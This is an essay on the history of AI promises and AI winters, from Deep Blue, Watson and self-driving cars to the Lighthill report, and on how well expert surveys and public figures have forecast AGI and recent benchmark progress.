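In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Forty years later, in May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. After one unexpectedly subtle move, Kasparov suspected that a person had helped the computer, much as viewers now suspect that hidden operators are controlling robots.

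Holloway's *The Golden Years of AI (1956–1974)* says that Deep Blue used the same main techniques as an early chess program that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote, which could beat beginners. Such programs look ahead through their own moves and their opponent's replies, score the resulting positions and assume that both sides will choose their best moves. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) produces about 1.5 million sequences, and looking eight moves ahead produces more than two trillion. Programmers found ways to skip most of these, but Deep Blue still used special chips to examine up to 200 million positions per second.

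By 2006 a chess program on an ordinary personal computer could beat the world champion, but work on computer chess did not produce a machine that could do much else.

### Watson, 2011

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat two of the most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one with many separate tests and pressed the buzzer when its best answer scored high enough. It won easily, although it answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities.

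The next day IBM announced plans for a medical version, with the first products expected in 18 to 24 months. IBM met that deadline and was selling Watson healthcare products in early 2013. But the products did not provide the help IBM had promised. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project before shelving it. In 2018 the medical news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" advice on cancer treatment. IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business in 2022.

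AI is harder to test on cancer treatment than on quiz questions, which have one correct answer, usually written down. A cancer patient's records may be incomplete, and doctors may disagree about the best treatment, so developers have no reliable answers to test against. Chatbots now answer medical questions for millions of people, but doctors still decide how to treat cancer.

### Self-driving cars

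In 1983 DARPA, the US military's research agency, chose self-driving vehicles as a test of its new AI programme. Haigh reports that the agency gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987, although research it had funded at Carnegie Mellon University proved useful later. In March 2004 DARPA held a 142-mile race across the Mojave Desert, and no vehicle got further than about 7 miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar race of 132 miles, which Stanford's Stanley won.

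Google started a self-driving car project in 2009, and in 2012 its cofounder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

But the desert had no pedestrians, and self-driving cars in cities also have to be safe. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death for every 80 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe by that measure, a company would have to drive them about 240 million miles without a death, according to the 3/n rule for trials without a failure. Accidents also set the industry back. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, a year after one dragged a woman along a street.

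Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, three years after Brin's deadline. The service has grown quickly since.

| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |

The first figure comes from The Star's *Waymo’s robotaxis make 50,000 trips per week in the US* (2024) and the others from InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Rides increased fivefold in the first eleven months and doubled in the next eleven. Much of the growth came from new cities such as Austin, Atlanta and Miami, according to Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. By March 2026 Waymo was operating in about ten US cities.

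When Waymo (2026) announced a $16 billion investment that February, one investor looked forward to its expansion into 20 more cities. Another said the cars have significantly fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers, though investors gain if people believe this. Waymo also announced that year that it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five cities.

Waymo's half a million paid rides a week show sustained capability, but only in areas the company has chosen and prepared for. Staff can also advise a car remotely in unclear situations. By comparison, Uber was handling more than 30 million trips and deliveries a day worldwide by late 2024.

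### Promises and arrival dates

"Routine" is a matter of judgement, and some of the dates in the last column could reasonably be five years earlier or later.

| Announcement or demonstration | What people promised, and by when | When it became routine |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown–IBM translation, 1954 | Translation in important fields by 1957–59 | Rough from 1997, fluent from about 2016 |
| Perceptron, 1958 | Recognising people and translating speech, no date | 2010s |
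| Shakey in *Life*, 1970 | Warehouse and factory work, no date | Carrying goods in prepared warehouses, 2010s |
| Chess prediction in *Life*, 1970 | Beating the masters by 1974–75 | 1990s |
| XCON, around 1980 | Checking and completing computer orders, no date | 1980s, at DEC |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Computers that reason and converse by 1992 | About 2022 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | A computer as chess champion by 1967 (Simon's prediction) | 2006, on ordinary computers |
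| Watson, 2011 | A useful medical assistant by 2013 | Never in the form IBM promised |
| Self-driving cars, 2005 race | Public use by 2017 (Brin's prediction) | 2020 in Phoenix, about ten US cities by 2026 |

### The Lighthill report

An AI winter is a period when AI research attracts less funding and interest. Histories of AI often describe two, one in the mid-1970s and another that began in the late 1980s.

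The document most often linked to the first AI winter is the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973), which Britain's Science Research Council commissioned from James Lighthill, a mathematician who had never worked on AI. He based his judgement on two months of reading and correspondence. He saw respectable progress in automating specific tasks and in using computers to study the brain, but was much more critical of general-purpose robots, which were supposed to connect the two.

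His main explanation was the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities that also makes it hard to look far ahead in chess. Programs could handle this growth only when programmers gave them a lot of knowledge about one problem, and that knowledge helped little with other problems.

Lighthill was right to distrust the predictions scientists sent him, including one that machines might be more intelligent than people by 2000. But his own expectations were too low. He thought that recognising handwriting was "completely out of reach" and that the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". He had good evidence that the methods of 1972 did not work, but he could infer little from it about methods that nobody had developed yet.

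John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", was one of Lighthill's critics. In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, he complained that Lighthill listed many people whose work he had consulted but no specific papers. McCarthy also argued that AI researchers study problem-solving for its own sake, which fit none of Lighthill's categories.

### Was there a first AI winter?

An introduction to the online copy of Lighthill's report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics that lasted almost a decade. IEEE Spectrum dates the first AI winter to the 1970s. Haigh disagrees in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), arguing that the council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh, and that it is unclear whether the report caused cuts anywhere else.

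In 1973, the US Congress passed a law that stopped DARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. The cuts that followed were therefore partly about the Vietnam War and the military's power over universities, not just a punishment for broken promises.

Haigh's best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the main American association for people interested in AI. It grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, about 23% a year, during what was supposed to be the worst of the AI winter. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books throughout the 1970s.

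However, membership figures measure interest rather than funding. A field can attract more people while its leading laboratories lose their grants, and Haigh accepts that the most prominent laboratories may have suffered. His figures are strong evidence against a 1970s winter if the term means a fall in both funding and interest across the whole field. There may still have been a winter if painful cuts at the best-known laboratories are enough to count as one.

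### The winter that researchers saw coming

Historians agree about the later AI winter, and the name was in use before it began. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott, the critic of wishful mnemonics, described a worst case that some people were calling the "AI Winter". *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published version of the discussion. In McDermott's scenario, which he thought unlikely, DARPA's vehicles would fail within five years, Japan would abandon its project and leave computing, every start-up would close, and researchers would rename their work to avoid the word "AI".

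Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, worried about large companies that had set up AI groups with people who had barely worked in the field. He expected these companies to complain to the government when the results disappointed them. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was less worried and thought government funding would probably continue for some time.

McDermott's worst-case scenario described the mood correctly but, as one would expect, exaggerated the damage. DARPA dropped its vehicle project and many researchers avoided the name "AI", but Japan continued its project until 1992 and some AI companies survived. Haigh's claim that the disaster happened "just as described" is therefore too strong.

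The makers of Lisp machines were among the first to suffer. Lisp was the main programming language for AI, and two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive computers with processors designed to run it. By 1987, cheaper general-purpose computers could run Lisp well enough, and the market for the specialized machines collapsed.

IEEE Spectrum attributes the fall of expert systems as a whole to their need for special hardware. Haigh puts more weight on the cost of maintaining the rules. Companies that had bought the software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total would have been about $6 million. DEC could easily afford that if it was saving $40 million, but a company saving $2 million could not. Cheaper computers explain what happened to the Lisp machines, but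 they would have made expert systems easier to buy, so maintenance probably better explains the decline of the software.

### How the announcements failed

Some developers chose a method that could never be enough. Japan's engineers could have added rules for another ten years without producing a modern chatbot, because people can't write down most of what they know about language. Hand-written translation rules worked better but never produced fluent text on general subjects.

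Other researchers had roughly the right method too early. Chess programmers mainly needed faster computers. Neural networks needed more layers, better training methods, and far more data and computing power than Rosenblatt had.

Shakey and Watson were narrow successes that people took as general. Both systems really did what audiences saw them do, but Shakey needed painted blocks and Watson needed questions with known answers. The 1954 translation program was another such case, since its developers had chosen both the vocabulary and the sentences.

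Lisp machines worked, but customers stopped needing them. The 1966 ALPAC report similarly argued that there was little need for machine translation. That was reasonable for a government with plenty of translators, but the report did not anticipate the demand that would appear when translation became free and instant. Hardly anyone in 1966 would have paid a translator to read them a foreign restaurant menu, but people now use their phones to translate menus.

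Observers can find it very hard to tell at the time whether a method is wrong or just too early. In 1970, many experts would have said that neural networks were a dead end and that logical rules were the future. Observers can more easily check whether a success is narrow, by changing the task or the room, and whether anyone will keep paying for the product.

### The AI effect

People often stop thinking of a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is called the AI effect. Few people who get directions from a phone think they are using AI, although finding a route was a research problem for Shakey's builders. At the 1984 conference, Schank said that the more his colleagues learned about making products, the less those products looked like AI.

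The history of AI looks worse than it was partly because failures kept the AI label while some successes went by other names. Haigh points out that many researchers who worked on neural networks during the second winter called their work "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". A reader who looked only for "artificial intelligence" would have missed much of the research behind today's systems.

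Enthusiasts often complain that sceptics unfairly change their tests for intelligence once a machine passes them. Sometimes sceptics do, but they can also have a good reason to change their minds. Before Deep Blue, someone could reasonably think that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue did it with only a very fast search and good rules for scoring positions. This was a real achievement, but it showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence.

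A writer for American Heritage once called real conversation with a computer an "ever-receding dream", because the programs in a contest were recognizable as programs after a couple of questions. Modern chatbots can talk sensibly about a huge range of subjects. People who used to say that conversation required general intelligence can still argue that chatbots lack it, but they ought to explain what was wrong with their old test.

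### How well can these cases predict the next one?

Six promises in the table had deadlines, and none was met on time. Even if these six were a random sample, up to 39% of such promises could still come true on time, according to the formula for trials without a success. But the sample is far from random. Two of the promises are about chess, and writers keep retelling these stories largely because the failures were memorable.

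Less famous promises about computing often did better than those about AI. Haigh notes that people in the same period also made overoptimistic predictions about computer graphics, databases and communication by computer, and that engineers eventually exceeded them. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, began much as expert systems did. Both were bold ideas that many people doubted, but they led to impressive prototypes, and university researchers helped found companies to sell them. Relational databases became a basic tool of nearly every large business while expert systems mostly disappeared, an outcome that investors could not have predicted from the early demonstrations alone.

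The long delays in translation, face recognition and conversation are not independent evidence either, because all three needed cheap computing power and large collections of digital data. Once researchers had both, they made progress in all three within about a decade. A forecaster who counts three failures before 2010 and three successes after it is partly counting the same cause several times.

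Recent promises can also look better than old ones because less time has passed. Dostert's prediction was 38 years late even by a generous measure, and Brin's was three years late. But a promise due in 2017 can't be 38 years late until 2055. The record therefore can't show that delays are getting shorter unless it includes recent promises that are still unfulfilled, such as Musk's million robotaxis.

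Haigh gives three reasons why early AI depended so heavily on a few government agencies: a handful of laboratories did most of the work, they needed expensive computers, and they had little to sell. The first two are still largely true of the leading AI companies, but those companies now have many paying customers. A critical report to one government would probably do less damage today than it did in 1966 or 1973. A sudden loss of investor confidence could do more, because the companies rely on investors to pay for the next generation of computers.

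## Have expectations of AGI run ahead of progress or behind it?

The best-known forecasts of human-level AI from the 1960s and 1970s were decades too early. But most people who predicted in 2025 what AI could do by the end of 2026 expected too little. Anyone forecasting AGI has to decide how much weight to give each record, and how much to change the forecast when a company demonstrates something new.

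### How much one demonstration should count

The rule for multiplying odds that applied to hidden robot operators also applies to AGI. Suppose a viewer thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If a company then demonstrates a new ability, the viewer should multiply those odds by how many times more likely the demonstration was if AGI is that close than if it isn't.

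If the demonstration was three times as likely with AGI near as without, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75 and the probability to 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 43%. If it was only 1.2 times as likely, the odds rise to 0.3 and the probability to 23%. The smaller factor is probably right for a backflipping robot, because a robotics company could build one whether or not AGI was close. A larger factor would be right for a single model that solved hard problems in many fields it had never trained for.

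Viewers should also adjust their expectations when a demonstration fails to appear. Suppose the factor of three came from a 90% chance of seeing the demonstration by a certain date if AGI is near, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The chances of not seeing it by then are 10% and 70%, so if the date passes without it, the viewer's 20% estimate that AGI is near should fall to about 3%. Viewers can easily forget this adjustment because companies don't hold events to announce what their robots still can't do.

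Small pieces of evidence add up. Five independent demonstrations that each multiply the odds by 1.2 would raise a forecast from 20% to 38%. But five videos of one robot on the same floor are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, and a feat the viewer was already certain they would see shouldn't change the forecast at all.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group, asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible. It defines this as machines that can do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from June to August that year, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put nearly identical questions to 2,778 researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined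 forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date for a 10% chance moved much less, from 2029 to 2027.

These dates depend partly on how analysts process the answers. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. For example, if three people give 2035, 2045 and 2100, the middle answer is 2045 but the average is 2060. The choice of method matters less for the change between two surveys, as long as analysts process both the same way.

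The wording of the question matters even more. The 2023 survey asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. That is 69 years later than the forecast for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, even though such machines should be able to do every job. The respondents probably hadn't thought through how the two questions fit together.

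The most recent large survey comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) includes an older poll by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for comparison.

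| Asked in | Who answered | Milestone | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| June–August 2022 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2050, if before 2100 |
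| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2047, if before 2100 |

The respondents and definitions differ, so small differences between the rows mean little. But experts in 2026 gave the same date as Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents had 15 years earlier, so the expected wait fell from 39 years to 24.

The LEAP dates are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert put the chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 at 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% some years later. (This is approximate, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.)

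### Did demonstrations move the dates?

OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the 2022 survey closed, and GPT-4 the following March. Over the previous six years, researchers' combined forecast had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, even though OpenAI had released GPT-3 during that time. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are therefore plausible causes of the 13-year change.

The surveys can't show that demonstrations caused the change. Most of the 2023 respondents had not answered in 2022. They had also had months to use the new models and read research about them, so everyday use, rather than any demonstration, may have changed their expectations. Metaculus, a forecasting website, offers a closer comparison because users can change their forecasts at any time. The site's predicted date for the first "weakly general" AI moved up by more than a decade in the first half of 2022, while Google,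 DeepMind and OpenAI were releasing a series of new models. But Metaculus users can see one another's forecasts, so some may have been copying others.

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Although AI improved a great deal in the nine months between surveys, about three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than that.

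Some forecasters give their reasons. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. His reasons included how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was, but also measured trends in the length of task that models can complete.

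To separate the effect of demonstrations from other influences, researchers would have to show a demonstration to a randomly chosen half of a group and then ask everyone when they expect AGI. Küster and colleagues did something similar with robot videos and found that the videos raised people's hopes for AI, but they didn't ask about AGI.

### Forecasts that were too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. He had already predicted that a computer would be chess champion by 1967. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists the 1965 forecast with similar ones. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved "within a generation". In 1970 *Life* quoted him as predicting it would take three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. In 1988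 Hans Moravec was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

A website that collects only failed predictions can't show how common failure is, and it can be unfair to careful forecasters. The site classifies a 1965 statement by the mathematician I. J. Good as falsified. Good said that an "ultraintelligent machine" was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century, but a forecaster could say that about an event with a 55% chance of happening and a 45% chance of not happening.

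The famous optimists were also unusual. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, which the AI researcher Donald Michie conducted in the early 1970s. Hardly any expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within ten years, and most of those who answered chose 50 years or more. Fifty years from the poll was about 2022, so the typical researcher's forecast has held up much better than Simon's.

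Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. A date in that range is close enough to interest an audience but far enough away that the forecaster avoids embarrassment if it is wrong. The LEAP medians were 24 and 21 years away in 2026, within the same range. They may still be right, but it is hard to tell the experts' median apart from forecasters' old habit of choosing dates about that far away.

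### Benchmarks and mathematics

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AGI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd included his own mistakes.

The largest of these concerned FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025 Todd, more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, predicted that the best AI system would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but the actual score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

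Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed that the future would be about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but it stayed on the new one. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a test. When a score is low, it tends to double at regular intervals. A model that goes from 2% to 4% may seem to have gained almost nothing, but three more doublings take it to 32%. Someone who expected another two points each time would have predicted 10%. (Near the top of the scale, gains must slow down because a score can't exceed 100%.)

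Researchers were even further off about famous open problems. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in the 2023 survey, they expected AI to need another 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that the median estimate was about 2054 in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, even though models had improved over the year. AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026 and, with one mathematician, another that November.

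The experts in LEAP's first survey were more optimistic but still too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they gave a 60% chance of AI helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had given only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had thought that solving problems with known answers might be much easier than having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

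Expectations ran ahead of progress on at least one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that respondents to a forecasting survey expected the best score to be 88% by the end of 2025, but it was 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half.

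The misses in Todd's review are also related. If better training methods improved mathematics, programming and sales together, forecasters who missed all three made one large mistake rather than three separate ones.

### Paid work

Benchmark problems are complete and self-contained and have known answers, which may not be true of a paying client's request. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

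Thirteen months later, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gave scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had therefore doubled about four times in just over a year. It can double only once more, because a second doubling would take it past 100%.

This is better evidence about AGI than FrontierMath, because many definitions of AGI include doing people's jobs. But the agent failed on nearly six projects in ten. A client who can't tell good work from bad would have to check everything, which could use up much of the saving. All the projects can also be done remotely, and a freelance brief leaves out much of an ordinary job, such as knowing which colleague to ask.

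Company leaders' forecasts on this subject were too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), from another anonymous site, grades Sam Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. That seems fair, since the best agent completed 2.5% of projects that October, though the forecast looked much less foolish a year later.

AI use and revenue have mostly exceeded expectations. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast may have been too high, since his median for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

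However, most forecasters, including Todd, were right not to expect AI to have large effects on national output or employment by 2026. A company can buy a capable model in a day but may need years to reorganise its work around it.

### Robots and Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He has promised to score them every year until 2050. He predicted that some developments would happen by a certain year, that others would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and that a few would not happen in his lifetime, by which he means before 2050.

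Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that he was "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. In the middle of the year he was confident enough to settle several predictions early. He had predicted that no robot would help elderly people with a range of physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) writes that no robot can yet do even one of these tasks repeatedly. He says the same of carrying a parcel from a van and putting it inside the front door, which he had hoped to see a robot do in a laboratory from 2025.

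Brooks had predicted that no lab would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any US house, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. He had seen no such demonstration by mid-2026, and he dismisses most humanoid videos as theatre on film sets with wide, clear floors. He cofounded the company that makes the Roomba, so he has experience with robots in real homes, though his current company sells warehouse robots without legs.

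Brooks's format makes it easy for a sceptic to score well. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the robot arrives in 2029 or 2090, and wrong only if it arrives before 2028. A forecaster could get a perfect score by choosing dates that are much too early to be useful. Brooks's dates were not trivial, because companies were promising many of these things sooner, but his score doesn't show that he knows when they will come.

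He also grades his own predictions, sometimes generously. In 2018 he predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as fulfilling this, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. But language models are a form of deep learning, as his own account of how they work makes clear, so a strict judge could mark the prediction wrong. He is harsher about his prediction that a conversational agent able to keep track of long-term context would be on sale by 2025. He says that chatbots still lack a proper memory and that he was too optimistic.

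Brooks's list contains nothing about research mathematics and little about programming, so his record provides almost no evidence about the areas where AI advanced fastest. It provides much stronger evidence about machines that have to work in the physical world. His general explanation, which covers both, is that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at very different speeds, and people mistakenly assume they all move as fast as the fastest one.

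SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches grew 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for any complex technology. He compares this with a prediction by the head of a humanoid robot company that its robots would be in 10% of US homes by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. If manufacturers make about 50,000 humanoids in 2026, production would have to nearly quadruple every year to reach that number, even if every robot went to an American home.

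### The boldest forecasters

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. Many readers thought this was absurdly fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated that progress on the things they could measure was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July their preliminary estimate was 75%.

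The average combines errors in both directions. *AI 2027* projected that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up software research in 2025. But the scenario projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's at about $65 billion that month.

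Company leaders also tended to predict progress too early, but not by much. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to expect whatever the leaders predicted within six months to take six to 18 months. The record looks worse in AI Forecast Ledger, where only one of the five high-profile predictions settled by September 2026 had come true. That prediction was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code.

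The two accounts measure different things. A prediction that comes true eight months late counts as a miss in the ledger but as nearly right by Todd's rule. That delay matters to someone deciding whether to sign a one-year contract, but hardly matters to someone choosing a career. Five predictions are also very few, and the site picks the ones that got the most attention.

### Who expects AGI soon, and what do they mean by it?

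Some prominent forecasters now expect AGI, or something beyond it, within a few years. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), had barely changed from earlier in the year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the group's latest forecasts, which all of its authors had changed sharply since August.

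Shane Legg currently puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). By minimal AGI he means a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports Demis Hassabis's forecast. His standard for AGI is a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

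| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that a company would choose over the world's best human AI researchers working without AI | Likely during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | About 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
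| LEAP experts | Nearly all non-physical professional work, at a limited cost | 20% chance by 2039 |

The last row is the experts' 80% chance of AGI this century multiplied by their 25% chance that, if it does come this century, it will come by 2039. Different definitions explain part of the gap between this row and the others. Most people couldn't have discovered general relativity, so a system could meet Legg's definition years before it passed Hassabis's test. LEAP's definition requires performance in the top tenth of every non-physical profession. But the AI Futures Project sets an even higher standard for its second milestone and expects it far sooner, so the forecasters also disagree about the speed of progress.

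A report by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, had the most influence on the AI Futures Project's forecasts. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

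They then extended several trends, including researchers' reports of how much AI helps them and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does. These trends put AI that can replace the best researchers between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when adjusted to match METR's estimate, and a later date if it also had to match a slower pace in May.

These methods all rely on recent measurements of AI's effect on research, several of them at a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true speed-up at Anthropic were at the bottom of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made errors, and they couldn't determine why their earlier model had been wrong. A result that was very unlikely under a model is a good reason to change the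 forecast, but also to trust the new version of the model a little less.

Legg and Hassabis work for a company that profits if people believe AGI is near. Legg's estimate still deserves some weight, because he gave even odds in 2011 that AGI would arrive by 2028, long before his company had a chatbot to sell. Under Todd's rule for company leaders, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would become two to nine years, or roughly 2028 to 2035. But Todd derived the rule from much shorter forecasts, so it may not work over such a long period.

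The LEAP panel has little to gain from predicting that AGI will come early, but it has underestimated progress on nearly every fast-moving measure. METR times skilled people on software tasks and works out the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. When LEAP's spring survey opened, the best model managed tasks of an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same experts didn't expect eight hours until 2030. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of 2026 and thought in October that this was on track. At that pace, models could easily reach eight hours in 2027.

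### Do the old failures still matter?

The case for caution starts with the long wait. Researchers have worked towards human-level AI for 70 years, and they haven't reached it. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has never happened yet. After n years without it, the chance that it will happen in the next m years is

m ÷ (n + m + 1).

With n = 70 and m = 4, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 4 ÷ 75, or about 5%. To raise that estimate to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 18 times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't, and no single demonstration provides evidence nearly that strong.

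But the rule treats all years alike. Researchers in 1970 shared a few slow computers, while companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. If the next four years contain more computing than the previous 70 combined, those 70 years rule out much less than they seem to. Simon and Minsky also had no measurements to extrapolate, so they guessed from a few puzzle-solving programs how far off solutions to the remaining problems were. Forecasters in 2025 had years of test scores, and those who expected the recent trend to continue did better than those who expected it to slow down.

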